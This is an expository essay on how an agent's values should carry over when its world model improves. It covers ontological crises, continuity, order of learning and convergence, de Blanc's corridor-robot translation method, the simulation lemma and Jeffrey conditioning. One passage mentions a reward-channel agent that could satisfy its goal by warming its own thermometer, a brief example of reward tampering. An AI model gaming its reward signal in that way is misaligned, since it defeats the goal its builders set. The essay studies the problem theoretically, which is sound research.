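# Do Values Change Smoothly as a World Model Improves? Continuity, Order of Learning and Convergence

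## How a change in beliefs can unsettle values

What people value depends on what they take the world to contain. Someone who wants to obey God, or to cure a disease, believes that God or the disease exists. Artificial agents are similar, because their designers have to state a goal in terms that the machine can represent. When a person's or machine's picture of the world changes, a value stated in the old terms may need restating, and it is often unclear how to restate it or whether the restated value is still the same one.

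### World models and utility functions

In decision theory, an agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal. Some agents do this without any representation of their surroundings. Levine's (2026) survey *Math for AI safety* gives the thermostat as an example. If someone wires a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will turn on the cooling whenever the room gets too cold. An agent that kept the room comfortable despite such changes would have to track which device does what. It would need a world model, which is a representation of what exists, how it behaves and what the agent will observe.

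Levine defines a world model formally. At each moment the world is in some state z, which the agent cannot see directly, and the agent receives an observation x. The world model has two parts. One is a probability distribution p over pairs of observation and state, which determines how likely each observation is in each state. The other is a rule T(z′ | z, a), which gives the probability that the world moves from state z to state z′ if the agent takes action a. The model need not be right. A delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the customer's address has a world model in this sense, and it will deliver the pizza to the highway.

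Learning usually means updating beliefs within a fixed model. The agent's belief is a probability for each state given everything it has seen so far, and new observations shift those probabilities while p and T stay the same. Levine admits that separating belief updates from model changes is somewhat unrealistic, since real agents revise their world models too. The hard cases for values arise from these revisions, especially when they change the model's ontology, the set of states or kinds of thing it allows for.

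A utility function gives each state a number for how good the agent takes that state to be. (Levine assigns numbers to whole histories of the world, but single states will do here.) The usual justification is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem: if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy four consistency conditions, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function, and that function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem only describes behaviour, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out that one may be able to fit a utility function and a world model even to an agent that acts purely at random. People often violate the four conditions, so a human utility function is an idealisation.

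A refinement is a change to a world model that draws finer distinctions or predicts better. Many refinements are harmless to values, or even helpful. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. At first each sees two possibilities, sharing and fighting, and values them equally. Then they notice that "sharing" covers several different outcomes. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so giving each the part they want suits both better than the vague option did, and the reverse division suits both worse. The old value of "sharing" lies between the values of the finer options, and neither party has to give up anything they cared about.

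Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, distinguish this kind of change from expansion. In their narrower sense of refinement, a new parent might realise that a child's sociability, a property the parent had never considered, affects how enjoyable the child's company is. In expansion, the parent might discover a new kind of tiredness, one that still lets a person function reasonably well, and so add a possible value to a property already on the list. They formally treat expansion as refinement too, since an agent who expects surprises can keep a catch-all possibility, "something else", and split it later. Here, "refinement" covers both.

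### A temperature goal meets quantum physics

In all of these examples the old terms survive. The harder case is when they do not, which de Blanc (2011) named an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The paper opens with the example of an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature.

For a simple gas, the goal is easy to write down. A state z of the classical world lists the position and velocity of every atom. The agent can compute the temperature T(z) from this list, since it is proportional to the atoms' average kinetic energy. If the target is 20 degrees, a suitable utility function is U(z) = −|T(z) − 20|. It assigns a number to every possible state and reaches its maximum of zero when the room is at exactly 20 degrees.

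Now someone replaces the agent's world model with a quantum one. The new model predicts better, perhaps including the readings on the agent's own thermometer. But its states are not lists of positions and velocities, because quantum particles do not have exact values of both at once. Atoms are not fundamental in quantum physics either, and de Blanc observes that the new ontology may not refer to them at all. U therefore has no value on the new states, and an agent that ranks its plans by U can no longer rank them. This is an ontological crisis, the situation of an agent whose values are stated in terms that its new world model does not contain.

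The agent could carry its goal over to the new model, as an engineer surely would, because physicists still talk about temperature. But the rule for carrying it over is an addition to U, and more than one rule is available. "Keep the average kinetic energy at this level" and "keep the thermodynamic temperature at this level" are equivalent for a warm, thin gas. They differ near absolute zero, because a confined quantum particle keeps some kinetic energy however cold it gets. The classical goal does not determine which rule to use. A rule that carries a utility function from one world model to another is a translation, and de Blanc proposes a way to compute one from the structure of the two models. The example below applies his method to a robot in a corridor.

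A program's values can be unsettled even if its theory of physics stays the same. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the online forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical program whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The program may revise its internal representation to save computation, and its programmers would then no longer know which part of the representation stands for carbon. According to the tutorial, this would probably happen long before the program formulated any new physics.

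An agent does not necessarily stop acting when its goal has not been translated into its new world model. The tutorial supposes that the diamond-maker can only entertain universes built from classical atoms, and then places it in our universe. As evidence of nuclear and quantum effects accumulates, the simplest classical hypothesis that fits is probably an enormous computer, itself built of classical atoms, that simulates a quantum world and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. Giving the agent better hypotheses does not help if its utility function returns zero for every world without classical atoms, because its choices would then depend only on the few improbable worlds that still have them. Its behavior would be hard to predict.

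One might avoid the problem by defining values in terms that never change, such as the agent's own sensor readings. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, and the temperature example shows why. The builder cares about the room, but an agent that cares only about the reading might do just as well by warming the thermometer. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against the opposite extreme, which it calls "reductive utility", where a utility function assigns numbers to complete physical configurations of the universe. That ties values to whatever physics the agent currently accepts, so the problem returns every time the agent revises its physics.

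Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* discusses the same difficulty in people. It imagines a species that values warmth in the world for its own sake and then learns that heat is disordered kinetic energy. Members of the species could conclude that there was never any heat, only moving particles, and despair. Or they could conclude that the moving particles are the heat, and go on valuing it. The article recommends the second response, and more generally that if X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X. It concedes that consistency alone does not support this rule, since an agent that has dropped warmth from its values is as coherent as one that now values kinetic energy. The argument instead appeals to people who have not yet settled the matter, to whom it may seem foolish to end up valuing nothing. That seems fair for heat, where the old concept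 and the new one match closely, but it is much less clear how far the appeal extends to other things people value.

The standard human example is loss of faith. LessWrong's entry on ontological crises describes a believer whose goals all come from a religious view of life and who must rebuild their preferences after losing that view.

### Final and instrumental values

A new fact can change an agent's instrumental values, the things it values for what they bring about, without changing its final values, the things it values for their own sake. Many ordinary changes of mind are of this kind and involve no crisis. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) gives the example of a person who must choose between two lottery tickets and has no preference until learning that the left-hand one has won. The person now strongly prefers that ticket, but has wanted a winning ticket all along.

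Strohmaier and Messerli call such preferences derived, and contrast them with fundamental preferences, which no other preference grounds or justifies. New information can change both kinds. In their example, an outgoing person receives a letter about the death of a loved one and loses all desire for company. The news causes the person to lose a fundamental preference without serving as a reason in their thinking about company. So a change in preference that follows a discovery is not necessarily instrumental.

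An example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows how hard it can be to tell whether a new belief has changed someone's final values or only corrected a mistake about how to achieve them. Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, so he takes it to the park. But Doggo is a simple, non-conscious robot made by mischievous aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in that way. Carlsmith treats this as close to a plain instrumental mistake, since Alfred meant to make a conscious puppy happy and walking a robot does not do that. On this reading, his final values have not changed. But Alfred may instead have been attached to Doggo in particular, rather than as one conscious animal among many, in which case the discovery would end something he valued for its own sake. One could also see the episode as a very small ontological crisis, since "Doggo's happiness" was part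 of Alfred's old picture of the world and corresponds to nothing in the new one.

On all of these readings, Alfred stops going to the park. Offering him a real puppy, for example, could provide further evidence. If he took to it at once and felt he had lost nothing, that would support the instrumental reading. Grief would count against it, though people can also grieve over a mistake. Alfred himself may not know which reading is true.

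More generally, a determined theorist can redescribe almost any change of values as instrumental. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss the best-known attempt, by the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker in 1977. Stigler and Becker argue that a heroin addict's tastes never change, because the addict has always wanted an underlying good, "euphoria", and heroin is one input for producing it. Changing fashions likewise serve a constant desire for social distinction. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that heroin acts on the nervous system, where preferences presumably reside, so it would be surprising if no fundamental preference changed. They add that defending fixed tastes in every case can take assumptions as arbitrary as the ones it was meant to remove, along with an implausibly detailed ontology inside the agent's head. This reply seems right, but whether a value counts as final or instrumental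 still depends partly on how finely one describes what the agent cares about. So does any claim that someone's final values changed or stayed the same.

### Three questions about learning and values

The question of continuity is whether a small improvement in an agent's world model should change its values only a little. De Blanc includes a version of continuity in the requirements for a good translation between models. If two models have nearly the same structure, translating between them should involve little more than relabelling states. Continuity matters to anyone who expects to learn more, because it lets a person make long plans on the assumption that modest discoveries will call for modest adjustments. Without it, a minor correction to the agent's physics, or to a person's view of how minds work, could overturn the goals of those plans.

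The question of path dependence is whether two people who read the same books and have the same experiences, but in a different order, can end up with different final values. Steele and Stefánsson show why a planner should care. They advise someone who expects their awareness to grow to value an outcome now as they expect to value it later, averaging over the later valuations they think possible, provided that they will have changed only by becoming more aware. If order makes a difference, there may be several such later selves who are equally well informed but disagree, and which one the person becomes may depend on which book they read first.

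Finally, do values settle down as learning goes on, or can they drift without limit? People often say that they ought to want what they would want if they knew enough and had thought it through. If values converge, there would be a definite set of wants that fits this description. If they drift endlessly, even in small steps, there would be no final answer to wait for, and the advice to learn more first would be somewhat weaker.

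These statements are rough. It is not obvious what makes a change of world model "small", for example, and the next section gives exact definitions. I chose the cases after it because each gives some reason to doubt at least one of the three properties. Some involve artificial agents simple enough that we can write down the whole world model and check what happens to the goal. Others involve people who have come to doubt free will or the existence of a self. The evidence about them is messier, partly because, like Alfred, they cannot always say what they valued.

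## What continuity, path dependence and convergence mean exactly

To say whether a small improvement in a world model changes an agent's values only a little, we have to measure both the improvement and the change in values. This requires a space of all the world models the agent might come to hold, and a distance d(M, N) between any two of them. It also requires a translation for every ordered pair of models (M, N), which takes a utility function U on M and gives the utility function τ(M→N)U that replaces it on N.

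### Measuring a change in values

Suppose M and N have the same states and differ only in the probabilities they assign. We can then measure the size of the change as the largest gap between any state's old and new utility. We first have to fix the zero and the unit of the utility functions, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves both open. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 changes no preference, but it makes every gap 1,000 times larger.

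To put utilities on a common scale as a model grows, it seems better to choose two reference states that every model contains, hold those at 0 and 1, and let other states fall outside the range. If we instead set the worst state to 0 and the best to 1, discovering a new best or worst state changes the values of the others. Suppose an agent puts a wasted day at 0 and a good day at 1, then discovers a possible outcome 100 times as good. Rescaling moves the good day to 0.01, although the agent still compares good days with wasted ones exactly as before. An ontological crisis may leave no pair of reference states that both models contain, in which case the size of the change in values is unclear.

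If the two models have different states, we also have to match the states of N with those of M, and the matching should not depend on the translation. De Blanc's method, for example, maps each new state to old ones and derives its utility from theirs. If we also used that map to match states, the old and new utilities would always agree, so continuity would be true by definition.

### Continuity

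A translation is continuous at M if, for every utility function U on M and every tolerance ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that whenever d(M, N) < δ, U and τ(M→N)U differ by less than ε on all matched states. So the change in any given utility function can be kept as small as we like by keeping the change in the model small enough. De Blanc's requirement that nearly isomorphic models get a nearly isomorphic map is similar but informal.

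The definition sets no limit on steepness, so a rule that changes utilities by 1,000 times the distance between models still passes. Someone making long plans would want the stronger Lipschitz condition, which limits the change in values to L times the distance for some modest number L. Every translation also satisfies the definition at a model with no close neighbours. If the nearest alternative to M lies at distance 0.2, then δ = 0.1 always works because no other model is that close. For models that differ in whole steps, such as a floor plan with one room more or fewer, only the rate of change is informative.

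An agent's values can change continuously while its choices jump. An agent that values option A at 0.51 and option B at 0.49 picks A, but if a tiny revision swaps the two numbers, it picks B. If no utility moved by more than ε, B was at most 2ε worse than A on the old values, so the agent loses little by switching. Other people may still care a lot about the switch if A and B are careers or treaties. A changed decision is therefore poor evidence of a jump in values, and yes-or-no questions can hide or exaggerate a gradual change.

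The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also has a continuity condition, but it applies to preferences within a single world model. It requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then the agent is indifferent between B and some gamble between A and C. An agent can satisfy this condition in every model it holds and still have values that jump from one model to the next.

### Path independence

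A translation is path independent if going from M to P by way of any third model N gives the same result as going directly:

τ(N→P)τ(M→N)U = τ(M→P)U,

where translating from a model to itself changes nothing. Putting M in place of P gives the loop condition. An agent that moves from M to N and back again should end with the utility function it started with. The reverse also holds. If every loop restores the starting values, then each translation has an inverse, and a detour through N cannot end anywhere other than where the direct route ends.

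Path independence is too strong a requirement if it covers routes on which the agent loses information. Suppose an agent values a fair division at 1 and an unfair one at 0.2, then adopts a coarser model with the single state "division", valued at 0.6. When it relearns the distinction, it may not recover its original values, because it can't work out from 0.6 alone which kind was better. For questions about the order of learning, it is enough to consider routes on which every step refines the model. If an agent can make two discoveries in either order and reach the same final model, path independence requires the same final values.

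Values can depend on the path of learning even if no single step changes them abruptly. Suppose a person's model has two numbers between 0 and 1, x for how much they have read about animal pain and y for how much they have seen of farms. A small increase in y adds x times that increase to the weight they put on animal welfare, and reading alone adds nothing. Someone who reads everything and then visits farms gains a weight of 1, someone who visits first and reads afterwards gains 0, and someone who mixes the two evenly gains ½. Each small step changes the weight by no more than the size of the step, so the rule is continuous. If the person who read first later forgot the reading and then the visits, their model would return to its starting point, but they would keep the extra weight.

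### Convergence

Let U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on be an agent's values after successive improvements to its model. They converge if there is a fixed U* such that, for any tolerance, the values eventually come within that tolerance of U* and stay there. U* is usually unknown in advance, so the practical test is to add up the sizes of the steps from each U to the next. If the total is finite, the values converge, because the movement after step n cannot exceed the sum of the remaining steps.

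Shrinking steps do not guarantee convergence. If step k has size 1/k, the total movement is 1 + 1/2 + (1/3 + 1/4) + (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) and so on. Each bracket is more than ½, so the total grows without limit. If step k has size 1/k², the total stays below 2, because each term after the first is smaller than 1/(k−1) − 1/k, and these differences add up to less than 1. By the same bound, the steps after step n add up to less than 1/n.

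Confining values to a fixed range does not stop the drift. Suppose a weight climbs by 1/k at lesson k until it reaches 1, then descends by 1/k until it reaches 0, and so on. Each crossing takes longer than the one before, since the agent has had about 2.7 times as many lessons by its end as at its start. After a million lessons, an observer would see steps of one millionth and probably conclude that the weight had settled, but it could cross the whole scale by about 2.7 million lessons.

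A sequence converges if the sizes of its steps add up to a finite total. It can also converge when that total is infinite, because steps in opposite directions can cancel. For example, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to about 0.69, even though 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit.

### Why the properties are independent

A famous example from probability theory, Pólya's urn, shows how a process can settle without having any destination. The urn starts with one maroon and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. Read the share of maroon balls as the weight an agent gives to some value. With n balls in the urn and a maroon share of p, a maroon draw raises the share by (1−p)/(n+1) and a brown draw lowers it by p/(n+1). These steps shrink roughly like 1/k. But maroon comes up with probability p, so the average change is exactly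 zero, and the share settles with probability 1. (Unriggability, a condition on agents that learn what to value while they act, is similar in spirit: the agent's own actions should not shift, on average, what it ends up valuing.)

The share of maroon balls is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Drawing a maroon ball first raises the average final share from ½ to ⅔, while the hundredth draw changes the share by less than one percentage point. So agents that start alike and follow the same rule can end up permanently far apart because of a few early chance events.

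Whether this counts as path dependence depends on the definition. The political scientist Scott Page, in *Path Dependence* (2006), argues that it doesn't, because the order of the draws is irrelevant. Three maroon draws and one brown leave the same urn in any order. Page calls this "phat dependence", an anagram of "path". A Stanford paper with the same main title, *Path Dependence*, includes the urn, because it calls a process path dependent when it is non-ergodic, which roughly means that its early history permanently affects its long-run behaviour. On the definition used here, the order of a given set of lessons, in this case the draws, does not affect the urn. The farm visits are a clearer case of order dependence. The rule is continuous and the weight settles once both lessons are over, but the level at which it settles depends on their order.

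History can also affect a process along the way without affecting its long-run outcome. In Page's "Balancing Process", each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, so every draw changes the odds of the next, yet the share of each colour always tends to ½. Page uses the Ergodic Theorem to explain when history has no long-run effect. A process with finitely many states, unchanging rules and a route from every state to every other has the same long-run distribution wherever it began. An agent's history can therefore permanently affect its values only if one of those conditions fails. In learning, the condition most likely to fail is that there is a route back to earlier states, since people seldom unlearn what they have seen.

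Values can also be continuous and independent of the order of learning without converging. Suppose models differ only in how many distinctions they draw, and the distance between a model with j distinctions and one with k > j is log(k/j), so that doubling the number of distinctions is always an equally large step. Adding the k-th distinction then moves the model by about 1/k. Suppose also that the agent's weight on something moves back and forth between 0 and 1 at that same rate. The weight is continuous because it never changes by more than the model does, and it is independent of order because it depends only on the number of distinctions, but it keeps moving between 0 and 1 forever.

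This example depends on the models never approaching a final model. Suppose instead that they approach some M* within the space, and that the translation is path independent and continuous at M*. Path independence means that the agent's values depend only on its current model, given where it started. Continuity then means that its values converge to those it would have at M*. Anyone who argues that values will drift forever therefore has to deny that there is a final model to approach, that values change continuously near it, or that the route there makes no difference.

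A threshold rule fails only continuity. Suppose an agent gives fish welfare full weight if its model puts the probability that fish feel pain at ½ or more, and no weight otherwise. Raising that probability from 0.4999 to 0.5001 moves the weight from none to full. The order of the evidence doesn't matter as long as the final probability is the same, and the weight converges whenever the probability converges to any value other than ½.

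### How far apart are two world models?

All of this depends on the distance d, and a poorly chosen distance can make the answer trivial. If d is 1 between any two different models, no model has close neighbours, so every translation is continuous.

At the other extreme, d might compare only what the models predict the agent will observe. The hypothetical diamond-maker explains its camera images by a giant classical computer simulating a quantum world. Its model predicts the same images as the ordinary quantum model, so the distance between the two is zero. But in the quantum model there may be a diamond in front of the camera, while in the other there is only a computer. Continuity allows no gap in utility between models at distance zero, so an agent can satisfy it only by being indifferent to what lies behind the images. An agent that cares about what exists will therefore have discontinuous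 values under this distance. That is hardly a defect in the agent, and its values might be smooth under a distance that also compared states.

A simple measure of the distance between two models is total variation, the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to the same event. For models P and Q, it equals ½Σ|P(s) − Q(s)|, summed over all outcomes s. A fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time are 0.01 apart.

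The Kullback–Leibler divergence, ΣP(s) ln(P(s)/Q(s)), measures the average loss of predictive accuracy from using Q when P is true. As Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) point out in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, it is not a true distance. Among other things, swapping P and Q can change its value. Suppose a person's old model gives miracles a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the new one gives them zero. Total variation puts the models 0.001 apart. The divergence is also about 0.001 if P is the new model, but it is infinite if P is the old one. Small divergence always implies small total variation (a result called Pinsker's inequality), so values that are continuous under total variation are also continuous under the divergence, but the converse is false.

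Total variation ignores how far apart the possible outcomes are. If one model predicts that a robot arm will stop at exactly 10 centimetres and another predicts exactly 10.1, the two predictions do not overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum. The Kantorovich metric measures the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one prediction into the other, which here is one millimetre.

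Computer scientists build on this idea with bisimulation, a way of deciding when two states of a process are equivalent. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same immediate reward and if every action leads from each of them, with the same probabilities, into the same groups of bisimilar states. Ferns and colleagues show how brittle this is, with an example of four states. When all four give no reward they count as a single state. Once one of them, v, gives the slightest positive reward, two others stay equivalent only if their probabilities of leading to v agree exactly. The researchers replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance between states s and s′:

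d(s, s′) = maxₐ ( c_R |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c_T K_d(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ),

where r is the reward, P gives the probabilities of the next state, K_d is the Kantorovich metric with d itself as the charge for transport, and c_R and c_T are weights. Since d appears on both sides, one starts with d = 0 everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until the numbers stop moving. In *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012), the same researchers prove that the best total reward an agent can get from a state varies continuously with such distances.

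Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend the idea to pairs of models with entirely different states and actions. They prove that the best rewards obtainable from two states, one in each model, differ by no more than the distance between those states. They also prove a triangle inequality, which means this distance is at most the sum of the two states' distances to any state in a third model.

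The formula can't be applied directly to an ontological crisis, because it contains the rewards of both models and the new model has no reward yet. The translation is supposed to supply it. If we fill in the translated reward, the two models count as close partly because their values are close, which makes the test of continuity circular. De Blanc avoids this by comparing predicted sensor readings instead of rewards.

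### The simulation lemma

When the reward stays fixed, the change in a policy's value is bounded by the change in the model's predictions. Kearns and Singh published this result in 2002, and it is known in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, as the simulation lemma. It applies to two models with the same states, actions and rewards, where each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, with γ < 1. If the models' predictions for the next state differ by at most e in total variation for every state and action, then the value of any fixed policy differs between them by at most γe/(1−γ)².

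*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this bound is looser than necessary. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 100. An error of e = 0.001 gives a useful bound of 9.9, but e = 0.01 gives 99, which is almost no guarantee. The usual proof adds another error of e at every step forever, even after all the probability has been misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two models' forecasts, which is still at least (1−e)ᵗ after t steps. This gives an exact bound of 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−e)), which is about 9 for e = 0.001 and 50 for e = 0.01.

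No general bound can be tighter, because in some cases the error equals this one exactly. One such case is a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, paired with a mistaken model in which the agent slips, with probability e per step, into a state that gives no reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training models differently, not from sharper analysis. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a less pessimistic version of the bound, which replaces the worst-case error with the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the approximate model. Errors about states the policy never visits in that model therefore don't loosen the bound.

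Lobel and Parr also show that the plan that looks best under a mistaken model falls short of the truly best plan by at most twice the bound. So modest errors about how the world behaves cause modest losses, provided the agent discounts the future heavily enough.

The guarantee covers only instrumental values. The lemma allows the two models' rewards to differ by up to some ε_R, but it takes ε_R as given. It assumes that final values changed little and derives that the value of plans changed little. It also requires both models to have the same states, so it does not apply to ontological crises.

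### Order dependence in belief

Philosophers and statisticians have studied how the order of learning affects belief, and their results show what to look for in values. Under ordinary conditioning, where evidence is learned with certainty, order doesn't matter. Someone who learns E and then F assigns any hypothesis H the probability P(H and E and F)/P(E and F), and the formula is the same if F comes first.

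Experience often changes the probability of a claim without making it certain. For such cases, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that if an experience moves the probability of E to x, the new probability of H is P(H | E)x + P(H | not E)(1−x). Under this rule, the order of experiences can affect the result. The following example comes from Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, with a piece of cloth added for concreteness. A person thinks the cloth is green cotton with probability 0.1, green but not cotton 0.2, cotton but not green 0.4, and neither 0.3. A look by candlelight moves "green" from 0.3 to 0.5, and then a touch moves "cotton" to 0.5. The person ends at about 0.489 for green and 0.5 for cotton. If the touch comes first, it changes nothing because cotton is already at 0.5. The look then leaves green at 0.5 and cotton at about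 0.452. Diaconis and Zabell proved in 1982 that updates to fixed targets like these give the same result in either order only if each experience, when it comes first, leaves unchanged the probabilities that the other one sets.

Wagner argues that order matters in this example only because of how the example describes the evidence. A probability of 0.5 after a touch reflects both the touch and everything the person believed before, so moving the probability of cotton from 0.5 to 0.5 is a response to different evidence than moving it from 0.452 to 0.5. Rudolf Carnap made this point to Jeffrey in letters of the late 1950s, and in 1978 Hartry Field worked out the remedy, which is to describe an experience by the factor by which it multiplies the odds. Because multiplication gives the same product in any order, the order of the experiences then makes no difference. Jeffrey tried a simpler version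 with ratios of probabilities instead of odds, but Wagner shows that in this example it produces intermediate probabilities that add up to 441/437 instead of 1.

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, apply the same idea to learning from other people. Suppose a voter is 40% confident that candidate X will win, reads a columnist who gives X an 80% chance, and then reads another who gives candidate Y a 60% chance. If the voter splits the difference each time and adjusts their other beliefs by Jeffrey's rule, their confidence in Y ends at about 59% or 63%, depending on which column they read first. If the voter multiplies odds instead of splitting the difference, the order makes no difference. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules meeting four mild conditions, multiplying odds is the only one that guarantees this. They also accept that order should sometimes matter. For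 example, a pundit who feels insulted at being asked second may give worse answers, so the voter receives different evidence.

Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that, under Field's remedy, repeating the same glance would multiply the odds each time and drive the person toward certainty, even though a tenth look at the same cloth in the same light adds almost no information.

The same applies to values. Suppose two people had the same experiences in opposite orders and now give animals different moral weights. If each experience multiplied the weight by a fixed factor, such as two, the order should not have mattered, and something else must explain the difference. If each experience instead set the weight to a particular level regardless of its previous value, the last experience would determine the weight, and the order would matter because of how people learn.

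Some writers on AI alignment draw an informal contrast between "regular" and "chaotic" reflection. In regular reflection, an agent resolves its uncertainty about what to value much as a Bayesian resolves uncertainty about facts, so the order of its steps does not matter and the process converges. In chaotic reflection, the agent has picked up many local rules, including rules for revising rules. It finds them unsatisfactory and tries to generalise them into something coherent, but the outcome depends on which rule it happens to apply first. The worry is that reflection always starts out chaotic, so an agent that later becomes regular would preserve whatever values its early accidents had produced. One reply is that an agent with a better understanding may reinterpret those early steps, and so need not treat the values it reached as binding. This helps only if the reinterpretation does not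 itself depend on those values.

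## A robot that finds its corridor is longer than it thought

The robot in de Blanc's example believes that its corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. De Blanc thinks the most plausible answer is that it should still go to the right-hand end. He allows, as a stretch, that it might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected, but he finds any other answer counterintuitive. Since the right answer is fairly clear, the example is a good test of a general method for translating values.

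### Matching states by what they predict

De Blanc's method applies to finite state models. At each step the agent sends a motor symbol x, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. For each motor symbol, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each transition between states, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The robot's motor symbols are "left" and "right", and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so the middle cells look alike. The symbols belong to the robot's body and stay the same when the model changes.

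The translation needs a map φ from the new model's states to the old one's. The map is stochastic, which means that it can answer "half the second cell, half the third". The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

U′(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) U(r).

De Blanc wants φ to meet three requirements. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they differ only in those labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism, though he does not say how to measure "nearly". He expects this third requirement, his informal version of continuity, to matter in practice, because two models of the same reality should both resemble it and therefore each other.

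To choose φ, the method also looks for a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction. (It need not be a true inverse, and between four cells and five it can't be.) The two maps let each model simulate the other. To predict a move in the new model, one translates the new state into old terms with φ, makes the move in the old model, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. A good pair of maps makes such predictions agree with the model's own, so the method minimises

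Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where 0 marks the old model, 1 marks the new one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over states. The first two terms score the old model as a simulator of the new one, and the last two score the reverse. (The printed formula has an extra factor in the sensor terms that gives the matrices the wrong shape. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

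### From four cells to five

De Blanc searched for the minimum by hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that improve the score. Different starts led to several local optima, maps that no small change could improve. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
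| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the old corridor corresponds to the same end of the new one, and the new middle cell is split almost evenly between the two old middle cells. A goal with utility 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere keeps those values in the new corridor, as intuition suggests.

The method does less well in the middle. Suppose the robot moves right from the new middle cell, which should take it to the fourth cell. In the old model, it starts in the second cell with probability 0.503 and in the third with probability 0.496, so after the move it is in the third or the fourth. The map φ⁻¹ sends the old third cell to the new fourth with probability 0.715, and the old fourth cell to the new fifth. The simulation therefore puts the robot in the correct cell with probability 0.503 × 0.715,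 or about 0.36, and at the right-hand end about half the time. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true for most cells, but the new middle cell comes back as itself with probability only 0.276.

The right-hand end is an easy goal to translate because the robot can see it. If the goal had been the old third cell, φ would give the five cells utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The score treats the two models alike, so the best map back to four cells is φ⁻¹, which gives utilities of about 0, 0.13, 0.86 and 0. The robot does not recover its original goal, so the translation fails the loop condition, although a strict test would use only routes on which the robot gains information.

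### A detour through five cells

De Blanc did not test whether the order of discoveries matters. A simpler rule than his algorithm, made up here for illustration, shows how it can matter. Suppose the corridor is 60 metres long and the models differ only in how many equal cells they divide it into. The rule gives each new cell the average utility of the old cells it overlaps, weighted by the length of the overlap. The robot starts with four cells of 15 metres and values only the third, which runs from 30 to 45 metres.

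With five cells of 12 metres, the third runs from 24 to 36 metres. Half of it lies in the valued stretch, so its utility is 0.5. The fourth runs from 36 to 48 metres, and 9 of its 12 metres are in the valued stretch, so its utility is 0.75. The other three cells get 0. The robot then moves to six cells of 10 metres, either from the five-cell model or straight from the four-cell one:

| New cell | Stretch | By way of five cells | Straight from four cells |
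|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–10 m | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10–20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 20–30 m | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 30–40 m | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 40–50 m | 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| 6 | 50–60 m | 0 | 0 |

Both robots now have the same model of the corridor. The one that went straight to six cells prefers the fourth cell to every other. The one that took the detour is indifferent between the fourth and the fifth, although half of the fifth lies outside the stretch it originally valued. Both columns add up to 1.5, so no value has disappeared, but the detour has spread it over three cells instead of two.

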